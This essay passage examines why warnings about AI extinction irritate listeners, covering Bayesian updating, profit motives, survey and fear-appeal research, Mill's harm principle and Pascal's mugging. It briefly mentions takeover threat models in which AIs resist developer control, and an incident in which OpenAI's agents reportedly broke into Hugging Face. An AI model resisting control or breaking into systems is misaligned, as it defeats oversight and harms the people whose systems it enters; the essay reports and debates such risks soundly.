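The two sides differ most over whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that safety methods must work the first time on a system capable of killing everyone, and that nobody can test them on such a system beforehand. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate stage in which AIs, like Microsoft today, can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that stage. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill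 You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says their extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence but was supported by "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

When Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared again on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, one reader replied that some dangerous behaviour may not show up until systems are very capable, so until then people can only reason about it. The reader added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a test, critics dismiss the test as artificial. Another reader's view is a good answer to the point about blackmail: it hardly matters whether an AI's preferences are alien, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish wishes would be dangerous too.

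Optimists also have trouble testing their view. They expect developers to keep fixing faults indefinitely, while pessimists expect this to last only until a system is strong enough to stop them. Both groups expect chatbots to behave well until then, so the good behaviour of today's chatbots is weak evidence for either view.

A safe decade would be stronger evidence against a confident warning than against a tentative one. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that AI poses no risk and that it has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. If ten years pass safely, the listener's confidence in the second view should fall only from 50% to 47%, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.47. If the second view had put the chance at 95%, confidence in it would fall to about 5%, because 0.05 / (0.05 + 1) = 0.048. Survival would therefore count heavily against somebody who was nearly certain of doom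 within the decade, but hardly at all against Hubinger. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain, but their prediction is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky deliberately doesn't say when that will be.

An irritated listener can still fairly ask what a speaker expects to see in the next year or two, and what would change the speaker's mind. Coxon, for example, treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign of worse to come, while Mitchell treated it as a result of poor security. Such an incident would do more to settle the disagreement if people on both sides had said beforehand how they would interpret it.

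Ball's related complaint, that Hubinger's percentage had no basis, is weaker. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) points out that risk managers often have to use rough, contested numbers based on expert judgement. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100, and neither figure came from a large trial.

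Price acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The engineers who warned against the launch had designed the part that failed, but nobody has yet designed a superintelligence. Hubinger's 10% is an informed guess, and a speaker who quotes it as a measurement deserves Ball's scorn.

### The speakers profit

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the industry's warnings "doom trolling". He wrote it in June 2026, after Anthropic published a report on the possibility that AI systems would improve themselves beyond human control. Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the AI companies believe their own warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich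 a few shareholders.

This leaves out the companies' main defence, that somebody will build the technology anyway and a careful developer is better than a reckless one. Newport mocks that defence, and Coxon blames similar reasoning for keeping worried researchers in their jobs. But people can sincerely believe something that also suits them, so the companies may mean their warnings even though they keep building. Listeners may still reasonably be annoyed when a company expects credit for being candid about a danger it is helping to create.

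In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, even if nobody is lying. He is responding to Coxon's assurance that the danger "is not a marketing stunt". OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, which investors will pay only for an enormously powerful technology. Serazio reasons that if AI is powerful enough to wipe out civilisation, it can surely also do routine office work such as answering emails.

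Serazio doesn't measure whether frightening claims attract customers or investors. He has studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, and the themes he mentions are entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes advertise help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. The companies apparently don't expect warnings of extinction to attract subscribers, though such warnings may still impress investors.

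Yudkowsky's predictions of superintelligence are a better example of a warning that promoted the thing it warned about. According to the Palladium essay, they inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to create the companies that are now trying to build it. His predictions could have had this effect even if he was sincere.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that many people follow the rule of thumb that most threats do not materialise when the people who talk them up gain from being believed. This rule is sensible for a door-to-door salesman, and a listener can reasonably apply it to a company's own report. It fits badly for Coxon, who left before his shares vested, and for university researchers such as Russell. They could still be wrong, and their warnings might benefit AI companies whether or not they want that.

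A profit motive also can't show by itself whether a danger is real, because profit can lead one company to hide a danger and another to advertise it. One of Newport's readers pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew about grave risks and hid them. Another replied that AI companies do the opposite, presumably for the same reason. The critics may have interests as well. Barnett and colleagues run an AI company, and they begin their essay by complaining that people accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

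Price recommends ignoring attacks on a messenger's character and motives unless they affect the credibility of the advice. A financial stake affects a company's credibility, so a listener who distrusts Anthropic should look for the same claim from someone without one.

### The warnings distract from present harms

Others suspected before Ball that talk of extinction works as a smokescreen. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, has also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the Lords' view and argues, on behalf of poorer countries, that wealthy people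 in the global North worry about future suffering while ignoring people who suffer now. It cites misinformation that was already spreading in Kenya before modern chatbots.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

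Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The headlines about extinction raised concern about it. On a five-point scale, their readers rated AI's capability to cause extinction 0.28 points higher than the control group did in Study 1 and 0.25 points higher in Study 3. If the warnings also distracted people from present harms, the same readers should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

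| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, half US and half UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of that many tests would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter standard. Only the increase of 0.18 in Study 1 clearly met it.

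The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only figure that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the stricter standard (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against a limit of 0.05). Study 3 was larger and found no such drop. It differed from Study 2 in that all the participants were American and each rated every statement about present harms, whereas people in Study 2 rated only one, picked at random. In Study 3, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and thought present harms more likely.

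The experiments can't show how years of coverage affect politics. A survey respondent can easily worry about both present and long-term risks, but parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited budgets. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants questions closer to politics, about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but their article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. Hoes is cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

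Price sees no reason to choose between the two kinds of risk, since regulators will have to deal with both and decisions made now may limit later choices. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this favours working on both together. That is easier for some policies than others. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would cover both fraud and runaway agents, while a ban on deepfake pornography would do nothing about superintelligence and would need separate legislative time.

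Critics are therefore probably wrong to say that extinction warnings make the public forget about deepfakes. They could be right that the warnings have crowded out laws against deepfakes, but they would need evidence from parliaments and budgets to show it. Listeners need no research to justify their annoyance when a speaker answers a question about fraud by talking about extinction instead.

### Other problems matter more

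Some people don't think the warnings distract anyone but still object to putting AI so high on the list. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the answers of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted the answers by theme and another checked the results. The table gives the main themes, and some answers fell under more than one. The interpretation in the last column is not from Rethink Priorities.

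| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Fact or value? |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% | Both: how likely and how near each danger is, and how much each one matters |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Fact |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Mostly fact, with a judgement about when to start preparing |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% | Fact |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Both: how large the benefits are, and what risk they are worth |
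| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | Fact |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Neither: it concerns why people believe the warning |

Even the people who named other priorities were often disagreeing about facts. One wrote that environmental change would "make us extinct way way sooner" than AI, and another that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Both would presumably rank AI higher if they thought it more dangerous. The sentence probably encouraged such answers, because it listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons may provoke a backlash, though some people who rejected the comparison might still support action on AI.

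Younger people were more likely to name other priorities, which came up in 43.3% of answers from the younger half of the group and 27.8% of those from the older half. Many of these answers mentioned climate change. The researchers had not predicted the difference and found it while comparing several groups, so they want to see it confirmed in a larger sample.

The people who said "not yet" often treated the weakness of current AI as reason enough not to worry. That follows only if AI will stay weak for a long time, or if there will be enough time to respond once it becomes strong. Such objections can also go out of date. In 2023, one person concluded that the danger was far off because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not take dictation reliably. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in counts against the view of some survey respondents that AI could only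 do as its programmers told it, though it does not show that extinction is near.

Very few of the answers sound annoyed. One person disliked "the fearful/pessimistic approach", and another thought that worried people had watched too many science fiction films. But the survey asked for reasons, not feelings, and Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the real causes of their opinions. Someone irritated by the sentence could easily have written that climate change was more urgent.

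Better evidence could change the mind of someone who believes that humans will always be able to switch AI off. It might not persuade someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate but still wants governments to help people who are hungry or ill today before spending money on AI risk. That person has made no factual mistake in weighing the harm some people are certain to suffer against a catastrophe that might affect everyone.

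## What changes when the danger is shared by everyone?

A doctor tells a patient that smoking will probably shorten his life, and the patient says he would rather go on smoking. A street preacher tells a passer-by that she is going to hell, and she walks on. If either warning is true, the person who rejects it bears most of the loss. Because the stakes are personal, the doctor and the preacher can give their warnings, accept the answer and leave.

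Now suppose someone tells a friend that AI may kill everyone, and the friend shrugs. The stakes are collective because, if the warning is true, the speaker and billions of people who had no part in the conversation may die along with the friend. Walking away would not get the speaker out of danger, so the speaker has a reason to keep talking that the doctor lacks.

### Mill on harming oneself and harming others

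The English philosopher John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. Other people may argue with him, try to persuade him or even beg him for his own good, but they may not compel him. Mill called each person the proper guardian of his own health, "whether bodily, or mental and spiritual", which covers both the smoker and the passer-by. Later in the book, he allows people to press advice on someone who doesn't want it, as long as the listener remains "the final judge".

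Mill thought the case changes once there is "a definite risk of damage" to somebody else. He thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. He also thought we may pity or dislike a man who ruins only his own life, but should be angry with him only if he harms others. That may be why people who warn about extinction sometimes sound angry with listeners who dismiss the danger, while a doctor whose patient ignores a warning about his own health would only sound sorry.

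It is often hard to separate a danger to one person from a danger to others. A smoker's family breathes his smoke, and a preacher may believe that unbelievers lead others astray. Mill acknowledged that nobody lives in complete isolation, but he argued that if a person breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person except himself, society can put up with the inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

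The people who may be endangering others are those who build and release AI systems. Most friends who dismiss AI risk do neither. Unlike the drunken policeman, they only hold an opinion, and Mill wanted "absolute freedom of opinion and sentiment on all subjects". He accepted that people can also do harm by failing to act, as when a bystander lets someone die whom he could have saved. But he thought society should hold people responsible for inaction only in exceptional cases that are clear and grave. The two friends agree that extinction would be grave but disagree about whether the case is clear.

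Mill's principle therefore supports regulating AI companies if the risk is definite enough, but it hardly justifies treating a sceptical friend as a wrongdoer. When Coxon complained about people "gambling with our lives", he meant the companies.

### Häggström and his friends

In *A friction in my dealings with friends*, Olle Häggström describes how such conversations feel to the person giving the warning. Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about AI. When friends ask what he has been up to, he answers gloomily because he refuses to whitewash the situation. The gloomier he gets, the kinder they become, which annoys him. He senses that they are trying to help with his state of mind because they don't believe in the danger.

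This time the speaker is the one irritated. The friends' response is reasonable given what they believe, because if AI poses no danger, the only harm is Häggström's own worry. They think the conversation is about his personal stakes, but he is talking about everybody's.

Häggström has tried several responses. Changing the subject keeps things pleasant but wastes an opportunity. Talking about remedies brings questions about China, Trump and market forces. He considers these questions valid but extremely hard, and a friend who only wants to play devil's advocate can easily use them to win the argument. He has also told friends that everyone shares the danger, so they have as much reason as he does to look for a solution. At least once, the conversation turned sour.

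One reader objected that the friends don't accept that they are in such a boat, so telling them what they have reason to do ignores their view of the facts. Häggström agreed that the remark typically doesn't help. The claim that everyone is in danger depends on the warning being true, so it can't persuade someone who thinks the warning is false, any more than a preacher could persuade the passer-by by saying that all of humanity needs saving.

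Another reader thought that arguing for AI risk looks much like evangelism from the outside. The speaker describes an imminent danger from powerful forces that nobody can see or test, and wants everybody to convert. A listener who belongs to another religion may sympathise with an evangelist without taking the message seriously, but can lose patience if the evangelist keeps trying. The reader added that much of this applies to activism in general, but thought religion was the closer comparison because concern about extinction can reshape all of a person's values and comes with its own texts and gatherings.

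Häggström used a religious example to understand his friends. He imagined a devout acquaintance who feared that a sibling would burn in hell for a same-sex relationship, and who asked him to assume hell is real and give advice. He thought he would find it very hard not to sound condescending, so he doesn't much blame his friends when they sound condescending to him.

Evangelism differs from warning about AI risk in that the preacher thinks a passer-by can save herself by believing. Someone who comes to believe in AI risk can't save herself that way and gains almost nothing personally.

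### What is one supporter worth?

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that a million supporters of AI safety measures together cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%, and that eight billion people are alive. On average, each supporter accounts for this much of the reduction:

0.01 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000001, or one part in 100 million.

Multiplied by eight billion people, that comes to 80 expected lives, which is an average over everything that might happen. No supporter could point to the 80 people, because one person's support almost certainly changes nothing but has a tiny chance of saving everyone.

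The supporter's own chance of survival also rises by only one in 100 million. If she would otherwise live for another 40 years, her life expectancy rises by about 13 seconds, far less than the afternoon she might spend writing to her representatives. She would also get the full benefit of everybody else's work if she stayed at home, which economists call free riding. A perfectly selfish person could therefore believe the warning completely and still do nothing.

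The speaker is thinking of the 80 lives and can't understand how anyone could be indifferent to them, but a listener who thinks only of himself has 13 seconds to gain.

Most people aren't that selfish, though. Someone who cares about a stranger only a thousandth as much as about himself should value 80 strangers' lives at 8% of his own, or about three of his remaining 40 years. If he accepted the numbers, that would easily justify an afternoon. So if he shrugs, he probably doesn't accept them. Suppose he gives the speaker's whole account a one in 1,000 chance of being right, and otherwise expects the campaign to achieve nothing. His afternoon would then save 0.08 lives on average, or one life for every 12 or 13 afternoons. That would still be worthwhile, so a listener who dismisses the matter entirely must have stronger doubts.

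### Why one friend rarely justifies pressure

The prospect of saving 80 lives doesn't by itself justify bad manners, because those lives depend on a supporter who does something, and a friend who mutters "I suppose you're right" over dinner may never do anything. Suppose a relaxed conversation gives the friend a 2% chance of becoming a supporter. Pressing harder would save 0.8 expected lives if it raised the chance to 3%, but lose 0.8 if it lowered the chance to 1%. The large number at stake increases the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of a success, and the experiments on reactance suggest that pressure often backfires.

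Pressure also has effects beyond one friendship. If a million supporters badger their friends, the campaign will get a reputation for it, even among people nobody has badgered. The speaker could also have spent the time on someone undecided.

Anyone with a big enough fear can use the same arithmetic. A friend who should give in to Häggström because the stakes are enormous should also give in to the evangelist, whose stakes are infinite. Listeners need some way to protect themselves against this, and insisting on reasons before agreeing is a good one.

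### Where the average misleads

The figure of 80 lives is an average, so one more supporter may add much more or much less than that. Suppose the million supporters matter only because they might get governments to sign a treaty that would cut the risk by two percentage points. Governments will sign once enough people support it, but nobody knows how many that is.

| Supporters needed for the treaty | Chance of success with a million | Average per supporter | Effect of one more supporter |
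|---|---|---|---|
| Any number up to 2 million, all equally likely | 50% | 80 lives | 80 lives |
| Any number from 900,000 to 1.1 million, all equally likely | 50% | 80 lives | 800 lives |
| Any number up to 500,000, all equally likely | 100% | 160 lives | 0 lives |

In the top row, the extra supporter has a one in two million chance of deciding the outcome, and 0.02 / 2,000,000 is again one part in 100 million. The average is correct in that row because nobody has much idea how many supporters are needed. It is badly wrong when the campaign is close to the threshold or already past it.

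Supporters also differ in influence. If 1,000 of the million are legislators, editors and senior researchers who together account for nine-tenths of the reduction, each of them accounts for saving 72,000 expected lives, and each of the others for about eight. Most people's friends are in the larger group. A speaker whose friend runs an AI laboratory has more reason to persist, but rudeness is no more justified.

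The percentage point could also be wrong, or even have the wrong sign. If AI companies are right that less careful developers would replace them, a campaign that stopped only the careful ones would raise the risk, and each supporter would add to the expected deaths.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

A listener who hears about a one in 100 million chance of saving eight billion people may suspect a trick. In a philosophical thought experiment about such tricks, called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay you tomorrow with an astronomically large reward. You are almost sure he is lying, but however small a chance you give him of telling the truth, he can name a reward that, multiplied by that chance, is worth more than your wallet. Most people think it would be foolish to hand the wallet over, although philosophers disagree about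 why.

In his wager, the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the comparison with AI. Its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was within the next decade. Their answers included 10%, 20% and 50%, and nobody said one in a sextillion. The author's own guess was perhaps 1%, which is about the proportion of people with red hair. These are ordinary probabilities of the kind that people plan around, though a critic may think they are all far too high.

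One supporter's share of the reduction is much smaller, and harder to judge. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests nobody needs to worry about Pascal's mugging at probabilities of one in a million or more, while one in ten billion looks suspicious. The one in 100 million in the example lies between the two. Lewis takes his cases from everyday safety work. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and airliners can land on the remaining engine. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators, and nobody considers this unreasonable.

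Lewis also points out that people can make a risk look negligible by dividing it into small enough parts. By his rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. A pedestrian could decide each time that looking isn't worth the trouble and be in real danger over a lifetime. Lewis therefore proposes asking whether the chance reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of dividing it. The example passes this test because the million supporters together change the risk by one in 100. Voting passes for the same reason, although one vote in a very large election usually has less than a one in a million chance of deciding the result.

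A reader of Lewis's essay replied that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. The reader would act on a one in a trillion chance that a new telescope programme would prevent extinction, if astronomers had calculated that figure from long observation. But a probability that somebody has more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The example of a million people cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point is weak on this point, because no record of earlier campaigns shows that they can.

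Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives sceptics a related argument. Evidence about very improbable outcomes is often too coarse to distinguish one tiny probability from another, which sometimes justifies treating them as zero. Lewis prefers a discount. A listener who finds the story outlandish can divide the estimate by 1,000 or more, but should then take the result seriously. The discount is fairer to the speaker, since rounding down can turn the listener's ignorance into a confident rejection. But the listener must still choose a number, and someone unfamiliar with the subject may have no basis for choosing 1,000 over a million.

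The charge of mugging fits better when speakers count people who don't exist yet. A commenter on the Pascal's wager essay argued that critics of longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, object to multiplying the small chance that the future will contain septillions of people by the value of all those lives, not to the small chance of extinction. Suppose the speaker in the example adds a septillion (10²⁴) future people to the eight billion. One supporter is then worth 10¹⁶ expected lives. For a listener who thinks the story a trillion times less likely than the speaker does, one supporter is still worth 10,000. No realistic amount of doubt makes the number small enough to dismiss, which is how the mugger's argument works. If the speaker counts only people alive today, serious doubts still make a difference.

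Another of Lewis's readers wondered whether people have developed a defence against swindlers by rejecting any argument that multiplies a flimsy probability by a huge payoff. The reader planned to test this but dropped the plan. If the idea is right, some of the irritation with warnings of extinction comes from a habit that usually serves people well.

It can be hard to tell what a sceptic is objecting to. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* complains that philosophers who dismiss AI risk usually leave it unclear whether they think the chance is negligible or think it acceptable to ignore a chance that isn't. Only the second view needs an argument about Pascal's mugging. Someone like Ball, who thinks the evidence is poor, can simply dispute the probability.

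### Risk to society and risk to oneself

Most listeners form impressions rather than doing this arithmetic, and they seem to form separate impressions of the danger to society and the danger to themselves. Tyler and Cook (1984), in *Mass media and judgments of risk*, tested what they called the impersonal impact hypothesis in three studies. They concluded that media reports mainly change how common or important people think a problem is in society, and have much less effect on how much danger people think they face themselves.

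*The Influence of Communication on College Students' Self–Other Risk Perceptions of COVID-19* cites a good deal of later support for the hypothesis and offers an explanation. News reports often give national totals of cases and deaths, from which readers learn little about their own risk. People judge that risk more from experience and from talking to others. If this is right, Häggström's conversations may affect people's sense of their own risk in a way that news coverage can't.

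The evidence about the media is mixed. Wang (2018), in *The role of personal experience and media exposure*, surveyed 572 American consumers about global warming and found that exposure to news and science media did not predict even their view of the risk to others. Becker (2024) reports that the psychologist Thorsten Pachur reanalysed an influential older study of how people judge causes of death, along with two later ones, and could not confirm its conclusions about the influence of the media. The finding that people judge the risk to themselves and the risk to others separately looks more secure than any claim about how the news affects those judgements.

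According to *The Influence of SNS on Policy Support to Mitigate Public Health Crises*, people nearly always rate their own risk below the general one. Fischhoff et al. examined a national survey from November 2001, two months after the 11 September attacks, in which Americans estimated the chance that each of eight events would happen to them within a year, and to the "average American". Respondents rated their own risk lower, as hundreds of earlier studies had found with other dangers, although in a random sample the average of people's own risks should match the risk of the average American.

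Something similar may happen with AI. *Other People's Problems*, presented at a conference in August 2026, describes surveys of music industry workers and students. The researchers expected people to see AI as a bigger threat to their colleagues' or classmates' jobs or skills than to their own. Early results support this prediction, but the researchers were still collecting data. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study of image generators in which people generally knew about risks to society, such as lost jobs, but overlooked legal risks to themselves, such as copyright claims.

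This kind of optimism can't be right about extinction, because nobody can be safer than average from an event that kills everyone. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of dying out in the next ten years, but puts their own chance of dying that way at only 1%, has contradicted themselves unless they expect something else to kill them first. Researchers could ask people both questions and see how many give different answers. A large gap between the answers would suggest that listeners take "humanity" to mean other people. It could also help explain why a quarter of American voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

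Campaigners often respond by making the danger more personal. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of "self-referential anchors", details that connect the danger to the listener's own life, among the reasons why extinction messages fail to mobilise people. Experimental research on environmental risks gives this approach some support. Kirby-Straker found that high personal relevance made people see more risk, intend more strongly to act, and have more faith in the recommended response. Describing an environmental risk as a health risk also strengthened their intentions to act.

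Warnings of a shared danger can make a listener feel that he is at risk too, which is true if the warning is true. But they can't make his own support more likely to save him, so he also needs to believe that joining others would achieve something.

### One victim or many

The sum of 80 expected lives counts every life equally, but people tend to respond less strongly as the number of victims grows, which psychologists call "compassion fade". People also tend to respond more strongly to one particular person than to a statistic, which is called the "identifiable victim effect". Tabi Ward tested this second effect on AI risks in an honours thesis, which she and her co-authors describe in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*.

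The team used ChatGPT to draft short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, then edited them for consistency. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

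Concern rose after every story, but comparing the versions gives better evidence. Readers of the statistical versions ended up 0.06 points less concerned than readers of the individual versions (p = 0.016). In a sample of this size, a difference with that p-value is at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. Vividness accounted for −0.04 of the −0.06, and the readers' sense of control over the risk for almost none. But the team did not vary vividness separately, so readers who were already more worried may simply have found their story more vivid. One figure caption in the post describes the individual stories as *less* vivid, but this appears to be a slip. The text describes them as more vivid, and the results make sense only if statistics lowered vividness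 and so lowered concern.

These results don't contradict the exercise and sunscreen experiment, in which vivid language provoked reactance. Ward's team measured concern, not annoyance, and the same story could raise both.

The post acknowledges that extinction is an awkward subject for this technique because it would affect billions of people and hasn't happened to anyone. Yet the most compelling story in the study was about an imaginary person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, while the other stories came from news reports. A speaker can therefore invent a victim and still hold people's attention. But people can be moved by that victim's death without learning why extinction would be worse.

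## Do frightening messages persuade or repel?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a danger. Anti-smoking films are fear appeals, and so are most warnings about AI. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions to subjects that make people anxious, which the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953. People stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker and reject the arguments, or forget the message and play down the threat. Ball's annoyance looks a lot like the second reaction, though he may not have been anxious at all.

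### Witte's model

Witte's *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) set out to explain why some frightening messages fail. According to Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*, Witte's extended parallel process model is now the most frequently used theory of fear appeals. In the model, thinking about a danger and its remedy can lead people to accept a message, while fear by itself leads them to reject it.

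Suppose a woman reads that radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, may be seeping into her house. She would go through these steps:

1. She judges the threat, which means how bad lung cancer would be (severity) and how likely she is to get it (susceptibility). If she decides that her street has no radon, she loses interest and the rest of the message hardly matters.
2. If the threat worries her, she judges efficacy. She asks whether a ventilation fan would clear the gas (response efficacy) and whether she could afford and install one (self-efficacy).
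3. If she is confident about both, she buys the fan, and psychologists call this danger control. If she isn't, she can still get rid of the fear, which they call fear control. She might avoid the subject, decide that scientists exaggerate, or make fun of the neighbour who told her about it.

Listeners can mock a warning because they find the threat implausible, or because they are frightened and see no way out. A researcher could tell these groups apart by giving sceptics the same warning with and without a convincing remedy. The remedy should make frightened listeners less scornful, but not those who think the danger is imaginary.

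### A danger that nobody can avert alone

ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, explains that when people can do nothing to reduce a risk, they reduce their fear instead by distancing themselves from the risk or denying it. A warning of extinction from AI comes close to that situation. Most people could write to a politician, so self-efficacy is not the main problem. But one person's support barely changes their own chance of survival, and experts disagree about whether a pause or a treaty would hold. If Witte's theory is right, frightening people about AI should produce a good deal of denial and derision.

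The speaker's best hope is that people judge what a large group could achieve and not only what they could achieve alone. The argument would then be about whether the remedy works, and research on fear appeals gives some support for this focus. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals changed intentions and behaviour more when they included information that the recommended action works. Assuring people that they were able to take it made no difference.

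The recommended actions in such studies are mostly personal, such as getting a tetanus vaccination. If the result carries over to AI, a campaigner gains little by adding that a letter takes only five minutes to write. Explaining why a licensing law would reduce the danger should help more.

### What the health experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest meta-analysis of frightening messages. It covers 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder message or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

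The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35) in the direction the message recommended, or about seven points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from the frightened group would outscore one from the comparison group about 58% of the time. The researchers also looked for signs that unwelcome results had gone unreported, the fault that inflated the terror management findings, and found none.

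Several features of the message and the request went with larger effects.

| Feature | Average effect | Average effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 with a statement | 0.21 without |
| Emphasis on severity and personal susceptibility | 0.39 with both | 0.12 with neither |
| How often people must act | 0.43 for a single action | 0.21 for a repeated one |

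These comparisons are between studies, so other differences could explain the results. For example, a team that asks people to get one vaccination may also be studying a different disease from a team that asks people to exercise daily.

The top row shows that messages offering no assurance still persuaded people on average, though only about half as well as messages that offered it. This counts against the strongest version of Witte's theory, which predicts that such messages will backfire because frightened people without a remedy always turn to denial. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably made things worse.

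In the 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the moderate one (a difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). That interval is wide enough to hide a real gain or loss. Still, a speaker who has already described a serious danger has no good evidence that a more gruesome description would help.

The results behind the average varied far more than chance would explain, and in some studies frightening messages had the opposite of their intended effect. In one study of bulimia, a frightening message with little assurance about the remedy had an effect of −0.60 on behaviour, while one with strong assurance had an effect of 1.40. Witte would expect this pattern, but each comparison involved only 22 people. Messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem came closest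 to backfiring generally. Their average effect was −0.11, though with only 18 samples it could easily have been zero or slightly positive. Researchers who are proud of their work on AI might react this way to a warning that AI will kill everyone, but no study in the database tested them.

The bigger difficulty is that 202 of the 248 samples concerned health. Only 13 were about the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with an interval that barely excluded zero (0.02 to 0.45). Tannenbaum and colleagues define a fear appeal as a message about the harm people will suffer if they don't follow its advice. That definition fits warnings about smoking much better than warnings about AI.

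In a 1965 experiment in the database, Powell gave groups of men messages about a threat to themselves, their families or the nation. The effect on their attitudes was −0.52 for the threat to themselves, 0.84 for the threat to their families and 0.01 for the threat to the nation. With 24 to 28 men in each comparison, these numbers are too noisy to rely on, but the threat to the nation apparently had no effect.

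Researchers also still disagree about the health evidence. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute that Kok and colleagues revived in 2018 by arguing that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Their argument drew a series of replies.

### Experiments on climate change and AI

Climate change is a closer comparison for AI because no individual can avert either danger. In the largest experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 treatments or to a control group that read a literary passage. One treatment was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Another had people write a letter for a child to read in the future, and another had them read about successful collective action.

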